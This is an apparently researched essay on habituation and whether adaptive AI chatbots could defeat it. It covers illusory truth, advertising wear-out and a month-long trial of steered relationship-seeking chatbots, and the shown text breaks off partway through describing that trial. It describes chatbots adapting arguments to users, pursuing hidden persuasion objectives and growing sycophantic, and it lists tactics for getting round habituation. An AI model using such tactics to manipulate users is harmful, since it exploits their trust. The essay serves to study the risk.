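# Habituation as a defence against persuasion, and whether adaptive AI defeats it

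## What habituation is and why it might protect people

People who see the same alert on a screen every day soon stop looking at it. Psychologists call this habituation, meaning that a response weakens because its stimulus is repeated. It is perhaps the most widespread form of learning, and it does not require a brain. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, mentions *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched, but reopens them and leaves them open if the touching continues.

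Advertisements, campaign messages and sales pitches repeat too, so habituation may give people some protection, without effort, against repeated attempts to influence them. An AI chatbot that records how each user reacts and adapts its next message might get around that protection. How worrying this is depends on what exactly repetition weakens and how closely a persuasive conversation resembles an alert that people have learned to ignore.

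### What counts as habituation

The technical definition of habituation is narrower than everyday use. Rankin and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, count a falling response as habituation only if tired senses or muscles do not explain it. *How the Brain Encourages Us to Ignore Rising Injustice*, a 2024 New York Times opinion piece, illustrates habituation with a café visitor who can no longer smell the coffee after twenty minutes because the olfactory neurons have stopped firing. By the strict definition that is sensory adaptation, whereas the office worker who ignores an alert can still see it. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion, as *Habituation to pain*, a scoping review, lists "adaptation", "extinction" and "fatigue" among other fields' names for the same decline.

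Extinction is the fading of a learned response. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell because food follows it will gradually stop if the food no longer comes. The same dog jumps at a loud noise without any training, and the fading of that jump as the noise repeats is habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a habit as an action that a cue sets off automatically. Clicking away an alert unread is a habit, whereas a worker whose eyes no longer rest on the alert has habituated to it.

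Experimenters can tell habituation from fatigue by changing the stimulus. If the response weakened through habituation, the new stimulus should get a stronger response than the old one was getting, and when the old one returns, the response to it should have recovered. An exhausted muscle would show neither sign. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, follow earlier writers in requiring both.

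### The characteristics

R. F. Thompson and W. A. Spencer drew up the classic list of the characteristics of habituation in 1966. Rankin and colleagues met in August 2007 to review it, substantially changed only a few items, and added a tenth on long-term habituation. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes most of the revised wording.

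With repetition, the response to a stimulus falls towards a floor, often exponentially and sometimes after a short rise. It falls faster and further when the stimulus is frequent or weak, while a very intense stimulus may produce no visible decline. If the stimulus stops for a time, the response returns at least in part, which is called spontaneous recovery. Over several rounds of repetition and rest, the response tends to decline more quickly each time. Further repetition after the response has reached its floor can still delay its later recovery. Some of the decline may last for hours, days or weeks. *Anticipatory and reactive mechanisms of habituation to visual distractors* (2025) reviews experiments in which people who had learned to ignore an irrelevant object on a screen were still ignoring it weeks later.

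Habituation is also partly specific to its stimulus. A listener who has habituated to one tone responds more strongly to a tone of a different pitch, but if the pitches are close, the response is still weaker than that of someone who had heard neither tone. This spread of habituation to similar stimuli is called generalisation. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, can revive the response to the original stimulus when the original returns. This effect, called dishabituation, also fades if the interrupting stimulus is repeated.

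The effect of frequency is less simple than the list suggests. Gershman discusses a 1970 experiment in which M. Davis habituated rats to a startling noise at short or long intervals, then gave them all the same test. The rats trained at long intervals startled less in the test. Longer intervals slow the decline in responding during training but seem to produce more lasting habituation.

Much of this comes from studies of reflexes. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues name startle in rats and limb flexion in cats with severed spinal cords as typical of the responses the list is based on. Work on startle cannot show whether a person's assent to an argument follows the same rules.

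### Why responses fade, and why some grow

The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed around 1960 that the nervous system builds a model of a repeated stimulus and compares each new arrival with it. Attention turns towards whatever doesn't match, so the response shrinks as the model improves. Sokolov never put this comparator model into equations, but in a toy version the response is the gap between the stimulus *s* and the expectation *e*, which starts at zero. If each presentation closes a fraction *a* of the gap, the *n*th response is *s*(1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1). With *a* at one half, a response of 100 falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5, which is the exponential curve mentioned in the list. In this model, a variation restores the response only in proportion to its distance from what the person already expects, so a reworded slogan may restore little of it even though the wording is new.

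Philip Groves and Thompson offered a different explanation in 1970, the dual-process theory. They proposed that repetition weakens transmission along the pathway from stimulus to response, but can also excite a "state system" that sets the general level of arousal. This excitation produces sensitisation, in which the response grows with repetition. The observed response is the net result of the two processes. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* reports that sensitisation usually prevails early in a series, which accounts for the initial rise in response, and that habituation takes over later. In some of the animal preparations that *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* describes, a gentle touch leads to habituation, while a forceful touch or an electric shock leads to sensitisation. If anything similar holds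 for messages, repetition could strengthen the effect of a frightening or enraging message, though it would weaken the effect of a bland one.

The two camps also disagree about dishabituation. In the dual-process theory it is just sensitisation, because the interrupting stimulus raises arousal, which strengthens responses. Steiner and Barry, who measured the skin's electrical response in people, argue that the interruption disrupts the habituation process itself. Schmid, Wilson and Rankin (2015), in *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function*, doubt that this result generalises to every sense and pathway. The dispute has some bearing on influence because, if dishabituation comes from arousal, a persuader who interrupts a stale campaign with something alarming also makes the audience more responsive to rivals, and to a friend who warns against the persuader.

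Allan Wagner's theory, which Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated on a computer, gives the surroundings a role in habituation. A brief stimulus activates most of the elements that represent it in memory. These then enter a refractory state and return to rest slowly, so if the stimulus is repeated soon afterwards, fewer elements are available and activation peaks at about half its first level. This effect fades with time. Over many repetitions, though, the place becomes a cue for the stimulus and sends some of the elements into the refractory state in advance, so the response stays low there. The evidence for this is mixed. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, conclude that habituation can be specific to its context in some cases, whereas Schmid and colleagues cite work in which long-term habituation of startle in mice was not. If habituation to messages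 were specific to its context, an appeal that people had got used to in an app might regain some force over the telephone.

Gershman treats habituation as a problem of inference. An organism cannot observe danger directly, so it estimates the strength of whatever lies behind a signal and responds according to the probability that this strength exceeds a threshold:

response = Φ((*m* − *ψ*) / *σ*)

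Here *m* is the estimate, *σ* the uncertainty about it, *ψ* the threshold, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. Repetition reduces *σ*. If the estimate is one unit below the threshold, reducing *σ* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the response from 0.16 to 0.02. If the estimate is one unit above the threshold, the same reduction raises the response from 0.84 to 0.98, which is sensitisation.

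In this model, repetition makes an organism more certain of what a stimulus is, and the response falls only if the stimulus turns out not to matter. This weakens the hope that habituation will protect chatbot users. A program that sorts out someone's tax return on Monday and recommends a savings account on Tuesday matters to its user, who has good reason to keep listening. But usefulness doesn't guarantee lasting attention, since rewards also lose some of their effect with repetition. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, apply the whole list to rewards and predict, for example, that an animal working for the same reward will slow down within a session and speed up again at the start of the next.

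### The argument in four steps

The worry about adaptive AI can now take the form of an explicit argument:

1. Repeated attempts to influence a person lose force.
2. They lose force because they are the same, or nearly the same, each time.
3. An adaptive system, meaning one that changes what it says to a person in the light of that person's earlier responses, removes the sameness.
4. Therefore the protection fails against an adaptive system.

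The argument seems to have no single author, but its first half is close to the view of the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow. In *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (2018), Doctorow writes that the words "Use Pear's Soap" on the side of a building must once have sold soap, but that people became inured to them through repetition and disappointment. The same happened with the game FarmVille and the teasing headlines of the website Upworthy. In a shorter post, *With repetition, most of us will become inured* (2018), he writes more generally that a large part of any population eventually adapts to any stimulus.

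These are anecdotes, and some have other explanations. Players may have left FarmVille because their friends had left. "Disappointment" also differs from the effect of repetition, since a buyer disappointed by a soap has learned something about the soap. In Doctorow's own example of slot machines, most people tire of the machines quickly, but the industry makes its money from the few who never do. The average response can therefore fall with repetition while the people who most need protection get none.

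Doctorow expects persuaders to keep finding new weak spots, but takes comfort that each one eventually loses its effect as people get used to it. This assumes that persuasion changes slowly, because a company has to pay for research into a new trick and then uses it on everybody. Writers on conversational AI describe much faster adaptation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, observe that an AI agent, unlike a static post, can change its arguments from turn to turn to fit what the user reveals. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, contrasts the billboard, whose motive everyone knows, with a personalised pitch in the voice of a trusted friend. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center describes wearable AI as a feedback loop around its user, and calls this kind of influence far more dangerous than mass-produced fake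 articles and deepfake videos.

Step three is the easiest to accept. Step two is the problem, because if influence fades for some reason other than sameness, variety will not restore it. Switching appeals can also mean using a weaker one. A system that replaces its most effective appeal with its fifth most effective may do no better than if it had repeated itself. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found little direct evidence when they surveyed the field in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. Most of the experiments they reviewed used simplified, one-off encounters, and they called for longitudinal studies that could detect habituation or its opposite, reinforcement.

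### Ways round habituation, and their limits

The characteristics of habituation suggest ways for a persuader to get around it. Habituation is partly specific to the repeated stimulus, so a persuader can vary the message. The response recovers when the stimulus stops for a while, so a persuader can wait before repeating the message. A strong, different stimulus also restores the response, so a persuader can interrupt the repetition with one. Responses to weak stimuli fade fastest, so a persuader can make the message stronger.

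According to the same list, each of these has limits. Waiting works less well each time, because the response declines faster after each recovery. If people respond as Davis's rats did, widely spaced messages may also leave more habituation than closely spaced ones. Interruptions lose their effect when repeated. Variation helps, but Vance and colleagues found that changing the appearance of computer security warnings slowed habituation without stopping it.

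Generalisation is the wider obstacle to persuasion, and its reach depends on which messages a person treats as the same. Someone tired of one sentence will still respond to another, but someone tired of an app that begs for attention may treat its jokes, compliments and reminders as more begging. Waiting for that habituation to fade achieves little if other apps keep begging in the meantime. Interruption would also be less effective, because Gershman's model implies that dishabituation is weaker when habituation is less specific to its stimulus. The model measures similarity as distance in a space of stimuli, which is straightforward for tones, but it is not obvious what the dimensions should be for persuasive messages. Candidates include wording, topic, emotional tone, speaker and purpose, and purpose is the only one a persuader cannot vary.

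But people can only generalise across messages that share a purpose if they can see that purpose. Smith and colleagues gave their experimental chatbot a hidden objective, and a user who takes each reply as ordinary advice has no basis for grouping the replies.

### An unselective defence

Habituation dulls responses to good advice as readily as to bad. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish persuasion that relies on facts and sound reasoning from manipulation that exploits cognitive biases, but none of the ten characteristics of habituation corresponds to that distinction. People can stop responding to a doctor's reminders as well as to a swindler's emails, and they tune out security warnings meant to protect them.

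Habituation can also wear down resistance. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot told Gledhill (2024), in *Just because we are used to something, doesn't make it OK*, that habituation is necessary, but that people also habituate emotionally to misinformation and discrimination. She described a study of how people get used to lying, in which volunteers lied for their own benefit at someone else's expense. Their first few lies produced a strong reaction in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Sharot and Sunstein (2024), in *Look Again*, extend the point to dirty air and authoritarian government. The four-step argument assumes that habituation weakens the pull of the message. But if a pushy chatbot makes a user uneasy at first, that unease is also a response to a repeated stimulus, and it may fade before the message loses its pull.

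### Four processes that can lower a response

A person's response to a message can weaken for reasons other than habituation. Advertising researchers call it wear-out when further repetition makes a message less effective, whatever the cause. In habituation, a person responds less to something because it is repeated, and needs no opinion about it or its sender. In hedonic adaptation, pleasure or displeasure fades, so a user may notice every compliment from a chatbot but enjoy each one less. Persuasion knowledge consists of beliefs about persuaders' tactics and motives. It lets someone discount a sales trick in wording they have never met before, and they may have learned about the trick by reading about it. Learned distrust applies to a particular source and follows evidence that the source has been wrong or misleading, which can be a single bad recommendation.

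Researchers can distinguish habituation from distrust of the sender and knowledge of the tactic by changing one thing at a time. After a month without messages, a habituated response should have partly recovered, but a person who has recognised a tactic will probably still recognise it. A new message from the same sender should revive a habituated response, but the person will distrust it as much as the old one. If the same message comes from a new sender, the distrust should go away, but the person should still recognise the tactic. An adaptive system that varies only its wording and timing is therefore well placed to overcome habituation, but much less well placed to persuade a user who has decided that it gives bad advice.

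## When repeating a message builds belief and when it wears out

The four-step argument starts from the claim that repeated attempts to influence a person lose force. Two well-established effects suggest the opposite. People tend to like a thing more after encountering it a few times, and to believe a statement more if they have heard it before.

### How repetition builds liking and belief

People who keep seeing an unfamiliar shape, or a character from an unknown script, usually come to like it more, even when nothing pleasant or useful comes with it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure and later falls, forming an inverted U. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency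 on the illusory truth effect*, put that peak at about 62 exposures.

The inverted U appeared for visual stimuli but not for sounds, and Montoya and colleagues concluded that existing models do not adequately explain their findings. Faces may be another exception. The magazine The Psychologist reports that one team looked for the effect with faces and did not find it, perhaps because people hesitate to say they dislike someone based on looks alone.

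The second effect is the illusory truth effect, which Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported in 1977. In three sessions, they asked people to judge whether plausible statements were true, for example that lithium is the lightest metal (true) or that the capybara is the largest marsupial (false). In the later sessions, half the statements were repeats. People rated these as truer each time, and as Hassan and Barber point out, false statements gained as much as true ones. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to take in and people have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth. Clear print and easily understood speech also make statements seem truer, even without repetition.

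Hardly any experiments had gone beyond three repetitions, so Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 27 times in one session. A week later, 57 participants rated these statements and some new ones for truth on a scale from 1 to 6. New statements averaged 3.64. Statements seen once averaged 4.26, and those seen 9, 18 and 27 times averaged 4.78, 4.72 and 4.87. The first exposure raised the average rating about as much as the next 26 combined.

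Perceived truth rose steeply and then levelled off, but it did not fall. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were too small to be statistically significant. A logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of exposure adds the same amount, fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Such a curve has no ceiling, so Hassan and Barber suggested that belief could in theory keep growing indefinitely. But the ratings flattened faster than a logarithmic curve does. If every doubling had added as much as the first exposure did, statements shown 27 times would have scored about 6.6 on a scale that stops at 6.

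Nerve cells fire less with each repetition of a stimulus, and some researchers take this decline as a measure of easier processing. Because the decline levels off, Hassan and Barber predicted that the truth curve would too. On their account, belief grows as the brain's response shrinks, so a researcher who saw only the neural response could wrongly take this habituation as a sign that the message was losing its effect.

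The illusory truth effect occurs even when experimenters warn people that the source is unreliable, and even for the claim that the earth is a perfect square. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition also increases belief in fake news headlines and conspiracy theories, and makes people more willing to share headlines. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The trajectory of truth*, tested four intervals between reading a claim and rating its truth, from no delay to more than a week. In the answers of 567 people, the effect was present at all four intervals but diminished as the delay grew.

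How much repetition increases belief also depends on whether most of the surrounding statements are true. In an experiment with 4,947 people, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* compared a setting in which most statements were true with one in which most were false. The effect was much smaller in the mostly false setting, where most participants did not show it and some believed a statement less because it was repeated. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* adds that people can take familiarity as a sign of fakery when the context of the judgement suggests it. People seem to treat repetition as evidence and interpret it according to what they expect of the source. A user who has found a chatbot right nine times out of ten is in the setting where repetition increases belief most.

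### Familiarity against tedium

Around 1970 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that repetition has two opposite effects, and that liking is their sum. A strange stimulus becomes familiar, so the slight tension it caused fades, but tedium also builds up. Most of the benefit of familiarity comes in the first few exposures, whereas tedium keeps growing, so liking rises, peaks and then falls.

Suppose that familiarity adds 8 points of liking at the first exposure and half as much at each exposure after that, while tedium takes away 1.5 points every time. After *n* exposures,

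liking = 16(1 − ½^*n*) − 1.5*n*

which gives 6.5 after one exposure, then 9, 9.5, 9, 8 and 6.75. Liking climbs fast, peaks at the third exposure and then slides, because the fourth exposure adds only 1 point of familiarity and costs 1.5 in tedium. By the eleventh exposure it has dropped just below zero, where it started.

In the example, the audience is well past the peak at the fifth exposure but still likes the thing more than it did after the first. Passing the peak therefore doesn't yet protect the audience, because wear-out can begin long before repetition does the campaign any net harm.

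It also shows how variety could help a persuader. If small changes to the message cut tedium to 0.5 points per exposure and left familiarity unchanged, liking would reach 13 at the fourth exposure instead of peaking at 9.5. But if the changes were so large that each message seemed new, familiarity would build more slowly and some of the gain would disappear. In Berlyne's account, a persuader wants the audience to recognise the message without being bored by it.

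Familiarity and tedium have no agreed units, so a researcher can choose values after the fact that make the account fit almost any inverted U. It explains why a peak might exist but does not predict whether the peak will come at the third exposure or the sixtieth. It also does not explain why sounds produced no inverted U in the analysis by Montoya and colleagues.

### Arguments and advertisements

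John Cacioppo and Richard Petty tested repeated arguments, rather than shapes or trivia, in a 1979 study that *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* summarises. In one experiment, 193 students listened once, three times or five times to a well-argued case for spending more on their university. Some learned that the plan would not raise tuition fees, and others that it would cost them $70 a quarter. They then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, spent three minutes writing down what they had been thinking, and listed all the arguments they could remember.

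Students agreed more with the version that cost them nothing. Agreement was highest after three hearings and lower after five. Students' critical thoughts became rarer and then more common again, while neutral thoughts, such as those about something else, kept increasing. The number of arguments a student remembered was almost uncorrelated with attitude change, so forgetting cannot explain the drop at five hearings. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions let people work out why a good argument is good, but that with more, boredom or the feeling of being pushed turns them against it.

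This explanation depends on the argument being good. Somebody who thinks harder about a bad argument should find more wrong with it. Garcia-Marques and Mackie had even found that people examine repeated messages less carefully. In *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* (2004), Claypool, Mackie and colleagues tried to reconcile the two findings by varying how much the topic mattered to the listener. They measured scrutiny by how much more a strong argument persuaded people than a weak one. Repetition widened that gap when the topic was relevant and narrowed it when it was not. Repeating a poor argument is therefore much riskier with people who care about the subject than with people who don't.

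*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015), which pooled experiments on the number of exposures, found that attitudes toward advertisements peaked later, at about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. When an advertiser should stop therefore depends on whether the goal is for people to remember a name or to like it.

The peaks at 3, 10 and 62 exposures vary too widely to support a general rule. A recorded speech demands several minutes of attention each time, an advertisement perhaps half a minute, and a shape on a screen much less, so people may tire of the speech first and the shape last. We can't tell from these figures how many times a chatbot can recommend the same savings account before the message wears out.

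The curve may not appear at all outside the laboratory. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, researchers showed people campaign advertisements against distracted driving every day for nearly two weeks. Compared with control messages, the advertisements made people think more about the message and resist it more, but did not tire them or change their attitudes. Most of these reactions showed no linear, logarithmic or curved trend over the period. Only anger grew with each exposure. That resembles sensitisation more than habituation, and growing anger would limit a campaign differently from fading attention.

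Repetition can also look like a sales tactic. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which readers saw the same sentence about the benefits of microcredit one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview. In the statistical model, repetition raised belief in the sentence directly but also lowered it indirectly, by making readers suspect an attempt at persuasion and trust the speaker less. Hassan and Barber saw no decline in belief even at 27 exposures, which may be because their trivia lists had no speaker to suspect. They say that a persuasive setting might have produced a decline.

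### New packaging and new reasons

Advertisers have long tried to postpone wear-out by varying their advertisements, and early evidence suggested that variety holds attention. In 1969 Grass and Wallace had viewers press a foot pedal to keep a television picture clear, and measured interest by the rate of pressing. Interest fell quickly once viewers had seen the same commercial six times, but six different commercials for the same product produced no significant loss. Grass and Wallace did not measure whether viewers liked the product. Burnkrant and Unnava measured attitudes in 1987 and found that variation improved memory for the brand but did not change attitudes.

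Schumann, Petty and Clemons (1990), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation*, suspected that these results mixed up two kinds of change. In what they called cosmetic variation, an advertiser changes the picture, typeface and wording but makes the same points. In substantive variation, the advertiser keeps the design but gives new reasons to buy. The researchers expected cosmetic variation to work on people who had little interest in the product and substantive variation to work on people who had a lot. They based this prediction on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory by Petty and Cacioppo in which motivated people weigh arguments and unmotivated people go by surface cues.

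In their first experiment, on cosmetic variation, 294 students watched a slide show of short programmes and 20 advertisements, some of them for an invented pen called the Omega 3. To make the pen matter to half of the students, the experimenters told them that they could choose a pen as a free gift and that the Omega 3 would soon be on sale in their city. The other students would choose a mouthwash, and believed that the pen would be sold only on the distant East Coast. Students saw the pen advertised once, four or eight times. The repeated advertisements were either identical or varied in the person endorsing the pen, the layout and the phrasing of the same six arguments.

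Among the students with no stake in pens, those who saw four identical advertisements liked the pen less than those who saw only one. Those who saw four varied advertisements liked it about as much as those who saw one. At eight exposures, variety no longer made a difference. For students who expected to choose a pen, variety made no difference at any number of exposures. Schumann and colleagues wondered whether the students had grown tired of the common theme, in which people from different careers all praised one pen. If so, this is an example of generalisation, because the students had begun to treat advertisements with different faces and wording as the same advertisement.

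In the second experiment, 200 other students saw the pen advertised once, three times or five times. This time all the advertisements looked alike. In the varied condition each one gave a different pair of arguments, for instance that the pen wrote at any angle and came in several colours, while in the other condition every advertisement repeated the same pair. This time the students who expected to choose a pen were the ones who responded to variation. After three varied advertisements they liked the pen more than students who had seen only one. The advantage of varied over identical advertisements again disappeared at the highest number of exposures, and students who did not expect to choose a pen showed no significant effect.

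The two results probably have different causes. New pictures kept students from liking the pen less, but did not make them like it more than a single advertisement had, which fits the idea that the pictures reduced tedium. New arguments did produce a gain, but students who saw three pairs of them had also been given six reasons to buy the pen instead of two. Because variety and information increased together, the experiment cannot show that variety itself persuaded anyone. The same ambiguity will affect any test of a chatbot that changes its arguments from day to day. If users are more convinced after a week, they may have escaped habituation, or they may have heard more good reasons.

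The evidence is also fairly thin. Several of the key comparisons only just reached or just missed statistical significance. For liking of the pen, Schumann and colleagues analysed students with and without a stake separately and did not test the difference directly, which makes the evidence that the groups differed weaker. All the repetitions took place in a single sitting, so the students' responses had no time to recover. Still, rewording was not enough to prevent wear-out with eight advertisements in an hour, which is evidence against the idea that an adaptive system can escape it that way. A system that could produce new and relevant arguments indefinitely would be better able to avoid wear-out, at least with users who care about the subject.

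### Does a second dose add to the first?

People forget little during an hour in a laboratory. Over weeks, persuasion depends on how long the effect of one message lasts and whether the next one adds to it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied both questions in three US survey experiments using partisan news.

The first experiment, on legalising marijuana, began in November 2017 with 7,385 people and surveyed them three times, about a week apart. In the part that measured persistence, the researchers assigned each person an article from the conservative channel Fox News, one from its liberal competitor MSNBC, or one about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.13 standard deviations, a small and only marginally significant shift. Two weeks later the estimate was larger, at 0.21. The MSNBC article had no detectable effect.

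The other two experiments, in 2021, measured opinions on whether the government should break up large technology companies. From a list of nine companies, people who watched an MSNBC video wanted to break up 0.49 more on average than people who watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23, about half as large. A Fox article had an effect at first but almost none a week later. The results varied by channel and measure, and many participants did not return for the second survey. But Baum and colleagues reasonably conclude that a single short exposure can affect opinions for at least a week.

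Accumulation was much harder to measure. The marijuana experiment compared people who read partisan articles in both of the first two surveys with people who read one only in the second. Two doses did not work reliably better than one, but the estimates were so imprecise that this is only weak evidence against accumulation. For Fox, the effect of two doses could have been anywhere from about five times the effect of one dose in the wrong direction to more than five times in the right direction. The experiment split its sample among nine combinations of articles, leaving at most 148 people in each group.

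Baum and colleagues then calculated how many participants an adequate experiment would need. Even if the second Fox article worked as well as the first, a pared-down version with three groups would need 12,146 people, and the full version with nine groups would need 36,439. If the second article adds less than the first, as they think likely, the required sample grows quickly, because halving the difference a study has to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. They conclude that experiments of this kind cannot in practice settle whether partisan media effects accumulate, unless researchers rely on strong modelling assumptions.

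This makes step one of the argument hard to test. An ordinary experiment on political persuasion could easily fail to detect that a second message had less effect than the first, or more. A study that finds no difference between one message and two has therefore usually not shown that repetition is harmless. Stronger treatments would make a change easier to detect, since the calculation assumes effects as small as those of the marijuana articles.

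*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 2,588 participants received either one message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and were followed for up to ten weeks. Three messages did not persuade people more than one did, but their effect lasted better at first. One week after treatment, durability was 83% with three messages and 32% with one. After eight weeks the difference had closed, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded in either group. There was no sign of a backlash.

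The second and third messages did little to enlarge the effect, but they maintained an opinion that would otherwise have started to fade. This hardly matters to a persuader who sees a person once before an election, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may gain more from renewing an effect before it fades than from making it larger.

### Responses that fade and responses that last

Repetition wears out some responses to a message but not others. Attention and interest fall fairly quickly when the message stays the same. Liking usually rises before it falls, with a peak that depends heavily on the material, and agreement with an argument can do the same. Familiarity and recall hold up better. Perceived truth rises and stays higher, at least for up to 27 repetitions of statements that nobody seems to be promoting.

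Whether repetition helps a persuader therefore depends on what the persuader wants. An app that needs people to tap a notification needs their attention, so habituation is a real obstacle. A campaign that wants people to accept a claim may do well even with those who have stopped noticing the campaign. The passer-by in Doctorow's example no longer notices the soap advertisement on the side of the building, but might still choose the familiar brand in a shop.

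Inattention may even help repetition build belief. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment by Hawkins and Hoch in which some people rated how easy advertising claims were to understand, while others judged whether they were true. The illusory truth effect was stronger in those who rated only ease. In another study, people who checked statements as they read them showed less of the effect, if they knew enough to check them. If habituation makes people stop examining a claim before they stop taking it in, repetition removes one of the few known protections against the effect.

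An adaptive system could exploit the difference by repeating the same claim with different examples, in different tones and on different occasions. The variety would slow the loss of attention, and the claim would still become familiar. No experiment described here has tested this over weeks of conversation. Most of what psychologists know about illusory truth comes from statements repeated word for word. They do not yet know how much of the effect remains when a speaker with an evident purpose rewords the claim each time.

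## How pleasure fades, and what a month with a friendly chatbot showed

People can keep believing a claim after they stop noticing it, but they rarely keep opening an app that bores them. A chatbot depends on users coming back, and many do because they enjoy the conversation. If the enjoyment fades, they might stop using the chatbot before it has influenced them much. This would protect them only if most of the enjoyment fades and people stop seeking things they no longer enjoy.

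### The hedonic treadmill

This fading is hedonic adaptation, which Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described in 1971 as a "hedonic treadmill". According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, they compared it to how people stop smelling a nice perfume or an awful aftershave, and argued that people also get used to new circumstances and return to a neutral mood. The comparison is loose because a fading smell is sensory adaptation.

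In a 1999 review, Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein separated two processes that can dull a pleasure. In desensitisation, a person responds less to the thing. In a shift of adaptation level, the person's idea of what is normal changes, so the thing gives less pleasure and its absence feels like a loss. If a chatbot's compliments stopped, a desensitised user would hardly notice, but one who had come to expect them would miss them.

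Researchers disagree about how fully people adapt. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable. Richard Lucas replied that "adaptation is not inevitable", as *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* recounts. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Ed Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted fully to marriage but often not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that recovery after the death of a spouse takes about seven years and may remain incomplete.

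Even the finding on marriage is disputed. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that the effects of marriage last, while *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* says that changes in happiness after a new job, a birth or a divorce usually disappear within a few months or a year.

A daily chat is a much smaller event than a wedding, so research on small, repeated pleasures is more relevant. *Moderators of wellbeing interventions* reports that people adapt faster to good events than to bad ones, and that they may adapt to activities meant to cheer them up, especially if the activities change little from week to week.

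Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky built the hedonic adaptation prevention model around that last point. People adapt more slowly to things that are varied, surprising and new, so variety should make a pleasure last longer. *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?* applies the idea to shopping, where it implies that people should spread their money over different treats. Applied to chatbots, the model predicts that a program will stay enjoyable for longer if it keeps changing what it says. Step three of the four-step argument makes the same prediction about influence.

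### Liking and wanting

The second assumption, that people stop seeking what they no longer enjoy, often fails in addiction. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from wanting, the drive to get it. The two normally rise and fall together. In their incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated use of a drug strengthens wanting but not liking, so an addict can crave a drug even after the pleasure has habituated and they barely enjoy it.

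If something similar happened with chatbots, fading enjoyment would be a poor sign that a user was becoming less dependent on one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by having people talk to chatbots of varying friendliness for a month and tracking liking and wanting separately.

### A dial for friendliness

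To vary friendliness in fine steps, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Some traits of its writing correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along such a direction strengthens the trait, and moving them the opposite way weakens it:

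new activations = old activations + *λv*

Here *v* is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, and *λ* sets its strength. The researchers started with thousands of pairs of replies, one that tried to build a relationship with the user and one that avoided doing so. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more probable and subtracting it made the second kind more probable. They applied it partway through Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

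At *λ* = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as though it cared about the friendship. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, so commercial products that year were already mildly relationship-seeking.

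A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation, instructed models' friendliness moved by around 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's moved by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In laboratory tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the lowest setting, −1.5, to 88.6% at the highest, 1.5. The people with warm models in the trial therefore probably had more sycophantic models too, and the results cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

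The main trial ran in spring 2025 with 2,028 British adults, whom the researchers chose to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Chance decided three things for each person:

- **Warmth:** one of five settings of *λ*, from −1 to 1, which stayed the same all month.
- **Topic:** either personal and emotional matters or debates about British policy, with a menu of 25 subjects in each case.
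- **Memory:** either a model with notes on the earlier conversations and an instruction to use them, or one that started afresh each day.

The researchers tested all 20 combinations of the factors, which let them use the whole sample to estimate each factor's effect. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the month.

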